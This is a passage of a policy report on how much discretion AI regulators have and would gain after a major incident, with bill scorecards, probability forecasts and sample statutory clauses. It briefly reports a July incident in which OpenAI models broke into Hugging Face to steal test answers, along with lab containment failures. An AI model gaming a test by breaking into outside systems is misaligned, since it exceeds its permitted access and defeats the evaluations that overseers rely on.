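- Standards: 0 if the regulator sets none, 1 if it sets requirements for plans, reports or tests, and 2 if it decides how safe a model must be.
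- Release: 0 if a developer can release a model without a prior government check, 1 if the government must test it first, and 2 if the government must approve it.
- Halts: 0 if the regulator has no power to stop a model, 1 if it must persuade a court, and 2 if it can order a halt itself.

The scores leave out who controls coverage because Hashim and colleagues compare the newest bills by their powers, not their thresholds. Among the others, the European Commission and the cybersecurity agency in the kill switch bill would have the most control over coverage, while California and New York legislators kept that control for themselves.

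| Text | Date | Status in December 2026 | Standards | Release | Halts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 2024 | Law | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| California SB 1047 | 2024 | Vetoed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| California SB 53 | 2025 | Law | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | 2025 | Not passed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| New York RAISE Act | 2025 | Law, from January 2027 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Great American AI Act | June 2026 | Draft, replaced | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
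| AI Kill Switch Act | July 2026 | Not passed | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | Not passed, since revised | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Late 2026 | Not passed | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | December 2026 | Draft | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| MONITOR Act | December 2026 | Not passed | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The average score rose from 1.6 for the five texts from 2024 and 2025 to 3.3 for the six from 2026. Most of the increase comes from the power to halt a model, which every new proposal since July has given directly to a federal official. The SAFE and MONITOR proposals have the same score only because the scoring leaves out SAFE's power to limit how fast capabilities grow.

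The three laws average 1.3, though, and the highest of them is European. Two governors weakened or vetoed their legislatures' stronger bills, and President Trump could do the same to a federal bill. Some of the apparent rise in 2026 therefore reflects that none of these proposals has yet needed a president's signature.

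## How much discretion AI regulators are likely to have after a major incident

A major AI incident would probably give US regulators more power to stop a model than to decide how safe models must be. There is about an even chance that Congress would pass no new law within two years of the incident. These judgments, and all unattributed probabilities below, are this report's own.

A major incident here is one that kills dozens of people, does at least $1 billion in damage, or harms children or consumers in a way that dominates the news for weeks. The forecast assumes that Congress has passed no AI law before the incident and compares what federal officials could decide two years after it with what they can decide now.

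### From past disasters to a number

Five of the seven disasters compared earlier led to a law within two years, and a sixth did so two months later. That comparison mostly leaves out disasters to which legislators never responded, so the true rate must be much lower. For a large and widely reported disaster, 40 percent is a reasonable start. Three adjustments follow:

- Add 15 points, because Congress has several bills ready and the companies, the safety groups and both parties say they want a law.
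- Add 5 points for the Democratic victory in November. The day after the vote, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought the party might reach 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. It would still need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. To override a veto it would need 11 Republican senators and 29 House Republicans.
- Subtract 10 points, because President Trump already has a voluntary scheme and would have to sign a law that limits him.

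The chance is 50 percent after an incident that few people understand. It is somewhat higher after harm to children, because bans are easy to write and hard to oppose. It is slightly higher after a disaster involving a model the government had cleared, because the president could no longer argue that the existing tests work.

Lavertu found that a spike in public attention by itself has no detectable effect on delegation. Whether legislators give a regulator more or less discretion therefore depends on how well they can describe the harm and whether they blame the regulator.

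| Incident | Chance of a federal law | Discretion over standards, if a law passes | Emergency powers, if a law passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control or a cyberattack that few people understand | 50% | Rises 65%, same 25%, falls 10% | Rise 80%, same 10%, fall 10% |
| Visible harm to children or consumers | 60% | Rises 20%, same 45%, falls 35% | Rise 15%, same 80%, fall 5% |
| Disaster with a model the government had cleared | 55% | Rises 35%, same 15%, falls 50% | Rise 60%, same 25%, fall 15% |

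Because formal powers would stay as they are without a law, the overall chance that emergency powers rise after a loss of control is 0.50 × 0.80, or 40 percent.

### An incident that few people understand

The closest precedent is the July breach, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. Within two days, House members had proposed the kill switch bill and the FRONTIER Act, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Both bills left most of the technical content to officials or auditors.

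Support for an emergency power is also bipartisan. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, backs a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). The Senate draft would let a company challenge a blocked release in federal court, though Stan reported in September that negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have.

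There is a 10 percent chance that emergency powers fall, because of clauses like the exclusive emergency power in the July FRONTIER Act. The outcome for standards is less certain than for emergency powers, because Congress could pass a kill switch and leave the rest, including standards, for later.

Legislators who want to go further could adopt the proposal in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). Developers would notify an agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, compared with 72 hours in the July FRONTIER Act. The agency would then contain the incident and take steps against future threats.

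### Harm to children or consumers

Legislators who can describe a harm themselves don't need an expert to define it. The EU showed this when it banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people. US forecasters expected something similar. In late 2025, traders on Manifold's *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law*, a play-money market, put the chance of federal limits on deepfakes by January 2027 at 43 percent and the chance of limits on models above a certain size at 13 percent. The market was small, so the gap between the two figures is more informative than either figure alone. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, canceled a committee session on legislation before the August recess and said he wanted to focus on child safety.

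A ban removes one decision from the regulator and usually leaves its other powers unchanged. The Federal Trade Commission would keep its authority over "unfair or deceptive" practices, so its discretion over standards would most likely stay the same. Emergency powers would change little, because this kind of harm usually builds up over months and a regulator can sue.

### A disaster with a model the government had cleared

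US officials have no formal power to clear models for release, but they already do something close to it. Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that OpenAI said the government had asked it to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it released the model widely on July 9 after talks about safeguards. The model was one of two in the Hugging Face attack, and Senator Mark Warner responded to the attack by calling for more government testing. But that attack began in OpenAI's own test environment. Legislators would have a much better reason to blame officials if a released model killed people after officials had examined it.

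After past disasters, legislators either kept the regulator they blamed and limited it, or replaced it with a new body that had wide powers. Suppose each outcome is equally likely:

- If Congress keeps the regulator, discretion over standards falls with a probability of 75 percent and rises with a probability of 15 percent.
- If Congress replaces it, discretion falls with a probability of 25 percent and rises with a probability of 55 percent.

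Averaging the two gives the 50 percent and 35 percent in the table. In either case, Congress would probably set deadlines, require regulators to publish their reasons for each clearance, and bar them from relying on a developer's untested assumptions. It could still expand their emergency powers, but would probably require them to use those powers when a test fails.

A testing body could also cause the incident. The legal research institute LawAI (2026) lists Britain's AI Security Institute alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the organizations that disclosed serious containment failures last summer.

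### What other forecasters expect

Published forecasts generally agree that an incident makes legislation more likely, but their estimates of how much differ widely. In 2023 the forecasting platform Metaculus held a workshop with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Participants estimated a 10 percent chance that by 2025 the United States would limit the computing power used in training, or 30 percent if a "moderate" AI catastrophe came first. Only five or six people answered each question, and a disaster needed only a public statement of concern from one senior official of a major power to count as a catastrophe.

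Forecasts of new federal AI requirements that did not assume an incident were fairly low. In mid-2025, the forecast on a question listed on Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025) was 35 percent that the federal government would mandate safety checks on AI models before January 20, 2029. In spring 2026, the forecast on Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* was 26 percent that it would impose a new requirement on AI companies that year. Both questions counted executive orders, so the implied chance of a statute was lower. Both forecasts predate the July breach and the Democratic victory.

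Some experts had expected policymakers to act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI". Kahn and Forlini asked several experts whether the breach would be enough. Connor Leahy, of the campaign group Control AI, said his contacts in Washington were "already freaking out quite a bit". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, thought the breach might not lead to regulation by itself but added to the shock of Anthropic's Mythos model. Just Security (2025) had warned that a single large disaster could turn the public against AI, as accidents turned it against nuclear power.

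In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) expected legislation eventually but thought a major bill unlikely in 2026. They have been right so far. Hashim thinks the midterms made strong legislation much more likely, though he and Irwin warned in October that nothing would pass without some Republican votes. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect the new majority to divide because voters elected many different types of Democrat.

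These are good reasons not to go far above 50 percent. The best reason not to go far below it comes from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. It points out that in January 2020 nobody would have predicted that Congress was about to drop its priorities and spend trillions of dollars. It also notes that the first US law on AI passed as part of the annual defense bill, so an AI law doesn't need its own place on the legislative calendar.

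### The first weeks

Officials would act long before Congress did. After a loss of control, there is about an 85 percent chance that the federal government would restrict at least one model within 30 days, whether or not its authority was clear. The June executive order said its voluntary testing program did not authorize mandatory licensing, but less than two weeks later the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. Bullock calls the controls' legal basis questionable and notes that the company got no due process.

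Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect intelligence agencies or the military to take over if civilian agencies aren't ready. Recent appointments support this expectation. The National Security Agency leads the June testing program, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the White House task force on AI. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry about secret evaluations that outsiders couldn't challenge. They also think companies could become reluctant to report dangerous capabilities if doing so might get a model banned.

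An emergency power is much less useful against a model that anyone can download, because attackers can remove its safeguards and officials can't recall the copies. After an incident with such a model, officials could still stop the next release.

### Who would get the powers

The next table gives the estimated chance that each body gains discretion within two years, taking into account that no law may pass. In each cell, the first percentage is for standards and the second is for emergency powers, both rounded to the nearest five. The state row gives the chance that at least one of the three states acts.

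| Body | Loss of control or cyberattack | Harm to children or consumers | Disaster with a cleared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department regulator | 30 / 30 | 10 / 5 | 15 / 25 |
| Department of Homeland Security | 5 / 15 | under 5 / under 5 | 5 / 10 |
| California, New York and Illinois offices | 40 / 15 | 25 / 5 | 40 / 15 |
| EU AI Office | 20 / 15 | 10 / 5 | 15 / 10 |
| UK ministers and regulators | 30 / 45 | 20 / 10 | 20 / 25 |

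All three main bills in Congress would put the regulator in the Commerce Department. Bullock doubts that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would make the work a priority, and a secretary with discretion over whether to halt a model could choose not to.

The Department of Homeland Security would gain discretion mainly if Congress passed something like the kill switch bill, which would be most likely after a cyberattack on power or water systems. Both departments could receive emergency powers, and some of the same events could trigger both sets.

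State laws have the most room to grow. Bullock describes xAI complying with California's law by publishing a bare, general safety plan. Illinois requires audits, but its law gives no explicit power to write rules for them, and the companies pay the auditors. The Progressive (2026) argued in April that the California and New York laws provide for ongoing oversight, not crisis response. States could add standards quickly after an incident, but they would probably leave shutdowns to the federal government. A federal law that overrode state laws would cut the state figures sharply. The Senate draft would override state laws, but the three main bills would not.

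The EU AI Office already has most of the powers American legislators are proposing, so it has less to gain from a major incident. Its most likely gain is a clearer duty on developers to report serious incidents, because LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that the scope of the existing duty depends on one disputed definition. The office also has the most to lose, because if it had evaluated a model that later caused a disaster, there is about a 20 percent chance that legislators would reduce its discretion over standards.

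A London think tank has warned that the British government lacks the emergency powers to respond to an AI disaster, according to TIME. It wants officials to be able to compel companies to share information and to restrict public access to their models. A government with a secure majority could pass such a law quickly, with few limits on its own ministers. The AI Security Institute would probably remain a testing body, while ministers held the new powers.

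### If Congress passes nothing

If legislators fail to act after a major AI incident, the result might resemble what followed the Deepwater Horizon spill. Officials would use their existing powers more aggressively, and judges would strike down some of what they did. The regulator's formal discretion wouldn't change, but companies would find it harder to predict what it would do next.

The White House also has its own alternative to a law. On September 29, 2026, the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord with President Trump. They promised internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, but set no dates. The dates came in December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX agreed to the following:

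- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

Under the voluntary safety pact that Trump and AI CEOs signed, the companies set the standards, so officials gain influence but no legal power. The auditors have no deadline. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) mentions a planned ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

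Outsiders will find it hard to check whether the companies keep their promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight pledges from 2023, but could only score what the companies had made public.

If a major incident involved a company that hadn't signed the accord, the president could ask the company to join and tell Congress that no law was needed. If it involved a signatory whose auditor had approved its controls, the accord's failure to prevent it would be evidence for a law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding. If Congress doesn't act after an incident, there is about a one in three chance that the president would try to make the framework binding by executive order.

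Companies may not become much more careful on their own after a major incident. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. A disaster harms the leader and the follower equally, so it cancels out when a company compares the two positions. In the model, a warning shot doesn't slow the race unless it leads regulators to make companies liable. The model probably understates how careful companies would become, because the company that causes an accident usually loses more customers and faces more lawsuits than its rivals. Still, its result is a good reason not to treat stronger pledges after an incident as a substitute for enforcement.

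### After attention fades

If an incident happened in March 2027 and Congress took 16 months to pass a law, the median in the earlier cases, the president would sign it in July 2028. If most of its measures started 18 months later, as in the SAFE draft, they would take effect in January 2030. By then, a president who was not yet known when drafting began would have been in office for a year, and AI would have advanced for almost three years since the incident. Emergency powers would start almost immediately, so for a year and a half the regulator could halt a model without any standards to judge it by.

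A regulator's budget will matter as much as the text of its statute. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its current budget, but Congress would still have had to appropriate the money each year. If public attention to an AI incident fades as fast as it did after the Deepwater Horizon spill, even the first full budget after the incident might come too late to benefit. A new regulator would more likely than not be getting less than its authorized budget by its third year.

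Hearings could partly make up for this. Democrats will run the committees from January, and Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, has called for "constant oversight" of frontier models by the government and independent experts. Hearings might keep the regulator from being lenient, but they wouldn't pay for staff.

### Signs that should change the forecast

Some of these signs could appear before an incident:

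- **A Gallup share above 5 percent for three months.** A lasting rise from October's 1 percent would add about 10 points to the chance of a law but shouldn't change the split between rising and falling discretion. Exit polls are a weaker sign. In an NBC poll cited by Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, which mixes worries about AI with worries about electricity bills.
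- **Four Republican senators behind one bill.** With the Democrats' likely majority, this would be enough to end a filibuster, and the chance of a law after an incident would rise to about 65 percent. The SAFE draft has one Republican backer, in the House.
- **A deal on state laws.** If Democrats accepted an override, a federal law would become more likely, and the state offices' chances of gaining discretion would fall by at least half.
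- **A binding version of the White House accord.** This would take about 10 points off the chance of a law and leave most standards with the companies.
- **Real money for CAISI.** A budget above $50 million would be better evidence that the regulator will be able to set its own standards than any clause in a bill.

Others would appear only afterward:

- **An official inquiry that blames the regulator.** Even if the incident began as a loss of control, the figures for a cleared model would then be the better guide. An inquiry that found a hazard nobody had tested for would point the other way.
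- **Close floor votes.** Lavertu found more delegation after periods of public concern when the House was divided. A narrow House vote would add about 5 points to the chance that discretion over standards rises.
- **A court ruling against an improvised ban.** If a judge threw out an order like June's export controls, Congress would have a clear gap to fill. The chance that a law expands emergency powers would rise by about 10 points, and the law would probably name those powers explicitly.

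## The cases for and against binding a safety regulator tightly

People who want safer AI disagree about how much power legislators should give an AI regulator, and a forecast of how much legislators will give it doesn't resolve that disagreement. Some want Congress to fix duties, dates and numbers in the law so that no later official can quietly drop them. Others want a regulator that can change its rules as quickly as AI changes.

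Both sides say they want technically competent regulation. An outsider could recognize a competent regulator by four marks:

- It uses current evidence. Specialists still use the tests it requires, and its decisions cite recent results.
- It corrects errors. When someone shows that a rule is too weak, too strict or pointless, it changes the rule within months.
- It attracts expert staff. It fills its technical posts, its experts stay for years, and they can repeat a developer's safety tests themselves.
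- It acts in time. It decides before a product ships and issues orders before an accident spreads.

These marks sometimes conflict, since a regulator that waits for better evidence may act too late. They also leave out whether voters share the regulator's goals. Officials could be expert, quick and up to date and still accept far more or far less risk than the public would.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

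The political scientist Theodore Lowi thought Congress had handed so much lawmaking to agencies that voters were losing control of government. In *The End of Liberalism* (1969) he warned of "the atrophy of institutions of popular control", a phrase James Q. Wilson quotes in *Juridical Democracy versus American Democracy*. Lowi argued that officials with vague powers settle policy with the organized groups they deal with, without voters. He wanted Congress to write clear standards into the law, an approach he called "juridical democracy".

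If legislators told a regulator to require "appropriate" tests of AI models, a few officials and about five companies would decide how large a chance of catastrophe everyone else must live with. In Lowi's view, elected legislators should make that decision.

Some legal scholars reach a similar conclusion from the Constitution. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give away its power to make law. The law professor David Schoenbrod (2019) has long argued that Congress has no need to delegate it. Bull adds that members who delegate to avoid blame help themselves but weaken Congress as a whole.

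Justice Neil Gorsuch proposed a milder test in his 2019 dissent in *Gundy v. United States*. He would let agencies find facts and "fill up the details" as long as Congress makes the policy judgment. Under this test, Congress probably couldn't just tell a regulator to make AI safe in the public interest. But it could order the regulator to keep the yearly chance that a model causes more than 50 deaths below one in 100,000, and let the regulator work out how to measure that risk and meet the limit.

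Lowi's complaint applies to Congress too, because companies lobby committees as well as agencies, though legislators at least vote in public. The accountability argument is convincing about how much risk to accept, since any voter can have an opinion on that. It is much less convincing about which test to use, because few voters or legislators could tell a good test from a bad one.

### Presidents who don't want to regulate

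Supporters of the detailed environmental laws of the 1970s and 1980s worried, more practically, that the EPA wouldn't do its job. In 1976 Congress ordered it to control hazardous waste. President Reagan's first EPA administrator, Anne Gorsuch, cut the agency's budget. She resigned in 1983 after the House cited her for contempt for withholding documents about Superfund.

A decade after the original order, the General Accounting Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that the EPA had made only limited progress. Representative James Florio, who requested the study, said the agency had ignored Congress's instructions to close loopholes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Waste Curbs Faulted*.

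Congress had meanwhile begun to do more of the regulating itself. It rewrote the hazardous waste law in 1984 and the Superfund and drinking water laws in 1986, and gave the EPA specific timetables. Resources' *Environmental Legislation in the Ninety-Ninth Congress* describes Congress as taking on the role of "direct regulator".

Congress had three reasons to bind agencies tightly. A president who dislikes a program can have an agency study it for another four years, but citizens can ask a judge to enforce a statutory deadline. An agency that has grown close to an industry can concede less to it once Congress has set the numerical limit. A detailed law can also outlast the anger that produced it, which matters if Moe is right that safety groups usually win only briefly.

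The EPA attributed its slow progress to a lack of resources and competing priorities. If so, a deadline would only have made it choose which work to neglect, and it would have been tempted to put work it could be sued for delaying ahead of work on the greatest danger.

A detailed law can also be wrong. In the hazardous waste law, Congress told landfill operators to install at least two liners and a system for collecting liquid, and specified where each part should go. The arrangement proved unworkable, according to Bull, and the EPA had to add to the design, which raised costs further. Even Bull, who usually favors detailed laws, thinks Congress should instead have told the EPA to require a system that prevents dangerous leaks.

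### Free to do nothing

A regulator with discretion to act on AI can also choose not to act. For example, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would give the commerce secretary an emergency power but would not require the secretary to use it.

Drafters can also let companies proceed when the regulator fails to act in time. OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law would have CAISI test frontier models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. The testing requirement would therefore bind companies only when CAISI had enough staff to test on time. Congress ended a similar default for new drugs in 1962.

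Leaving definitions for later can also stall a law. In 2022 Congress passed an act requiring companies to report cyber incidents, and the Institute notes that four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents they must report.

Defenders of discretion can reply that legislators can force a regulator to decide without telling it what to decide. This is a good answer if the regulator is slow or overworked, but a poor one if its leaders oppose its mission, because they can decide on time and still require very little.

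### When alarm sets the priorities

The best-known argument for giving experts more room starts from public alarm itself. In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge, argued that the United States spent enormous sums on some small risks and neglected larger ones. Todd Zubler's 1994 review of the book retells several of his examples:

- At a toxic waste dump in New Hampshire, an extra $9.3 million went on making the soil safe for children to eat on 245 days a year instead of 70. No children were eating dirt there, because the site was a swamp.
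- A rule on fires in aircraft cabins cost about $100,000 for each life it saved, while a rule on hazardous waste cost about $4.2 billion. At the price of the first rule, the money spent on one life under the second would have saved 42,000.
- A rule on sewage would have saved one life every five years, but it encouraged incineration, which would have caused two extra cancer deaths every year.

Breyer thought that alarm and regulation reinforce each other. People misjudge unfamiliar risks, and Congress responds with strict but erratic laws. Scientists can't say exactly how dangerous most substances are, so the agencies' decisions look arbitrary. The public then trusts regulators less and demands stronger action. In 1990 the EPA's scientific advisers compared how the public and experts viewed various risks. The public worried about industrial pollution of rivers but hardly at all about radon,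 a natural radioactive gas that collects in houses. The experts ranked radon as the greater risk.

Breyer's remedy was a small, prestigious group of career officials who had worked in several agencies and would set priorities across the government, away from daily politics. He argued in the book that the public can follow one group with published criteria more easily than a mass of scattered decisions. At Breyer's Supreme Court confirmation hearing in 1994, Joe Biden, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, called him "presumptuous and elitist". Zubler agreed with much of Breyer's argument but thought Breyer hadn't said where the group's authority should end. He also cited evidence that workers judge the dangers of their own jobs fairly accurately.

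The argument applies only partly to AI. Breyer could compare the public's fears with reasonable estimates of the harm. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that an AI model escapes control and causes great damage, so nobody can show that the public is overreacting. But Breyer is probably right about priorities. Legislators who act after an escape will write rules about escapes, and a regulator that has to assign staff to those rules will have fewer people looking for new dangers.

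### Experts stay where they can use what they know

Gailmard and Patty (2007) argue in *Slackers and Zealots* that discretion can give officials a reason to become experts. This case for discretion doesn't depend on how well the public judges risk.

Their model has a legislature and an official who may serve for two periods. Some officials, the "zealots", care about policy, while the "slackers" care only about pay, and legislators can't tell them apart. Learning the subject takes effort, but an official who has learned it can see the shock that will affect the outcome, as the agency does in the earlier model of an AI regulator. Legislators decide how far the official may move the policy. In the second period, jobs outside government pay more, and legislators can allow more room to an official who has become an expert.

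1. Slackers never learn the subject, because expertise brings them nothing, and they leave for better pay.
2. Legislators want to give no discretion to an official who hasn't learned, since that official knows no more than they do.
3. Zealots learn the subject and stay if they can expect enough discretion in return.
4. If they can't, everybody leaves after the first period, and the agency only carries out instructions.

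Gailmard and Patty conclude that a legislature can have "either politicized competence or none at all", meaning it can't have an expert with no views on the subject.

The earlier model can show how much this might matter. Legislators' best limit on the agency was 7 and their expected loss was 7.2, assuming the agency saw the danger without any effort. Suppose instead that its officials must spend effort worth 25, in the same units as the losses, to become experts. The officials want an outcome of 3, and their loss from any other outcome is the square of its distance from 3. All these numbers are invented.

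| Limit on the agency | What officials gain from expertise | Do they learn? | Legislators' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 29.7 | Yes | 7.2 |
| 4 | 20.7 | No | 42.3 |
| 0 | 0 | No | 33.3 |

If the officials remained experts, tightening the limit from 7 to 4 would raise the legislators' loss only from 7.2 to 10.8. But under the tighter limit, expertise is no longer worth the effort. Without it, the officials can't see the shock, so they loosen the rules by 3 every time, and the loss rises to 42.3. Legislators would then do better to allow no discretion, which leaves the agency with even less to offer an expert. In this way, an alarmed legislature could cause the incompetence it feared by tightening control.

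This argument fits AI less well than most regulation. Gailmard and Patty assume that an official's expertise loses at least some of its value outside government, but AI companies pay very well for people who can test models. Tight control would give engineers less reason to work for a regulator, though it wouldn't stop them from learning about AI. Discretion is one of the few things a regulator can offer that a company can't, but in the model, no realistic amount of discretion makes up for outside pay that is too high.

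Legislators have other ways to attract experts. Gailmard and Patty find that officials put more effort into learning if their jobs are secure, and that higher pay helps keep them in government. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) model pay and promotion in public agencies and conclude that the right personnel policies depend heavily on whether officials' skills are valuable in the private sector.

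Discretion also has a drawback, because someone who turns down a company's salary to regulate AI probably has strong views about it and will use any freedom to act on them. Legislators who share those views will see this as dedication, but others will see it as bias.

### Rules that go out of date

Writers on AI policy mostly argue for discretion on the ground that nobody yet knows what the right rules are. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares a speed limit with a duty to "drive at a reasonable speed". A driver knows exactly how to obey the speed limit, and the police can easily check compliance. The broader duty is harder to enforce, but it still makes sense in fog or on a road built after the law passed.

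One proposal for frontier AI is to begin with broad duties, such as keeping risk to an acceptable level. Regulators and outside experts would closely watch how developers meet those duties, and governments would urgently build up the regulators' expertise. Rules would become more specific as good practice emerges. A few could be specific from the start, such as one listing the information developers must report about their models.

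Schuett and colleagues base this advice on several assumptions, including that people understand the risks poorly, that safety methods are immature, and that a regulator can judge a company's safety measures more easily than it can write detailed rules for them. They say a more rule-heavy approach might be better if any of these assumptions is wrong. They also warn that companies can game precise rules, as Volkswagen did when it built diesel cars that cheated on emissions tests.

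Nuclear power is a partial exception to the proposed order of principles first and detailed rules later. US regulators started with detailed rules and moved toward principles from the 1990s, after the rules had proved burdensome and had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident. But early nuclear regulators knew more than the industry because the US military had developed the technology first, whereas AI companies know more than their regulators.

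Supporters of the FRONTIER Act make a similar case. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for keeping today's technical standards out of the statute, where he expects they would become "at best quantitatively misguided and at worst non-applicable". Andrew Freedman, who runs the group Fathom, says in a collection of endorsements published by Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work".

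But the bill gives much of this flexibility to private verifiers and the developers who hire them, not to the regulator. King expects competition to keep the verifiers good, because no developer wants one with a reputation for being slow or incompetent, and the Commerce Department could revoke the license of a biased one. A developer might still want a verifier that was fast, competent and lenient.

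A flexible regulator is also easier to capture. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that those who know the technology best, which in AI means the companies, can keep swaying a regulator that revises its own standards. Schuett and colleagues accept that capture is a danger but suggest that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. The Institute's safeguard is ordinary administrative procedure, in which the regulator announces each change, takes public comments and gives its reasons. That would slow the regulator but let outsiders see what each party had asked for.

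Supporters of fixed rules can reply that legislators can amend them, but legislators seldom do so quickly. Congress passed major clean air laws in 1970, 1977 and 1990, and Bull notes that agencies still issue rules under statutes that are nearly a century old. When legislators do amend a rule, it may be to help the industry, as with the cockpit-alert deadline for the 737 MAX and Japan's 40-year limit on reactors. Legislators may therefore leave a rule that is too weak unchanged for years but fairly promptly change one that costs a large company money.

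### What the disagreement comes down to

Much of this dispute depends on three factual questions: whether a regulator is more likely to do nothing or to do the wrong thing, whether legislators will revisit the law, and whether the regulator can hire people who understand AI.

A rough calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how the first two interact. Suppose that legislators revisit a law every seven years, the gap between the first two clean air laws. Suppose also that a willing regulator updates its tests every 18 months, an unwilling one never requires any, and an outdated test is worthless.

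| How long a test stays useful | Share of the time a test in the statute is useful | Share of the time a willing regulator's test is useful | Fix the test in the statute if the chance of a willing regulator is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 14% | 67% | 21% |
| 3 years | 43% | 100% | 43% |
| 5 years | 71% | 100% | 71% |

If tests go out of date within a year, legislators should leave them to the regulator unless they are nearly certain that it will do nothing. If tests last five years, a modest risk that the regulator will do nothing justifies writing them into law. The table somewhat overstates the loss from outdated tests, since they may still catch something.

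Different parts of an AI law call for different amounts of discretion. Tests for dangerous capabilities probably go out of date within a year or two, so a regulator should choose them. A duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours and protection for whistleblowers could both still be useful in a decade, so legislators lose little by writing those themselves. Schuett and colleagues also think the right level of detail varies by requirement.

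Hiring may be the hardest of the three problems. If a regulator has no experts, its updates will be late or bad, and the advantage of discretion shrinks. CAISI's small budget and lack of a permanent leader are good reasons to be cautious about giving it wide powers immediately. But fixed rules don't solve the problem, because a regulator without experts can't tell whether a developer has passed a test that Congress wrote.

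### Designs that combine the two

Legislators can use four designs to bind a regulator on some points and leave it free on others. The sample clauses below are invented to illustrate these designs.

Congress can fix a duty and a date but leave the technical content to the agency:

> From January 1, 2029, no developer may release a covered model until it has completed the tests that the Agency requires by rule. The Agency shall issue the rule by July 1, 2028. The rule shall require tests for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the Agency shall choose the methods and passing scores. If the Agency has not issued the rule by January 1, 2029, a developer may release a covered model only after giving the Agency access to it for 90 days.

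The last sentence is a hammer, a default that takes effect if the agency misses its deadline. It contains no technical detail, so it won't go out of date. Companies would dislike a 90-day wait for every model, so they would press the agency to finish its rule instead of lobbying it to delay. The clause is much less effective against an agency that issues a trivial rule on time. A court could strike down a rule that ignored the evidence, but the lawsuit might take years.

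Legislators can also require scheduled reviews:

> By March 1 of each year, the Agency shall publish a review of every test it requires. For each test, the Agency shall name the most recent evidence it considered, and shall keep, change or withdraw the test and give its reasons. If the Agency misses this date, its tests remain in force, and any person may ask a court to order the review.

Congress rarely requires agencies to review their regulations or let them expire. In Bull's sample of statutes, about 34 percent set a deadline for issuing a regulation, but fewer than 10 percent set one for reviewing it, and only about 5 percent included a sunset. Bull would like more sunsets and cites Idaho, which let all its regulations expire and then reissued the ones it still needed. A sunset suits an ordinary regulation better than a safety test, because opponents could get rid of the test just by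 keeping the agency too busy to renew it. The sample clause therefore leaves the old tests in force. An annual review would, however, take up much of a small agency's time.

A third design lets the agency move a threshold within limits:

> A covered model is one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The Agency may raise or lower this number by rule, but not above 10^27 or below 10^25, and by no more than a factor of three in any 12 months. The Agency may also cover a smaller model that scores as high as a covered model on a test of dangerous capabilities.

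King recommends both main features of this clause. He would let the regulator move the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold in either direction and would cover models that score high enough on designated tests. The upper and lower limits on the threshold would stop a hostile agency from exempting everyone and an overzealous one from covering every startup. They would also help the agency in court, since it could point to boundaries that Congress set.

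The limit on speed could leave the threshold out of date. If a new method let developers build equally capable models with a tenth of the computing power, the agency would need three rules over two years to lower the threshold to match. The test of dangerous capabilities is meant to catch such models in the meantime, but it works only if the agency can run it.

Finally, Congress can keep the largest changes for itself:

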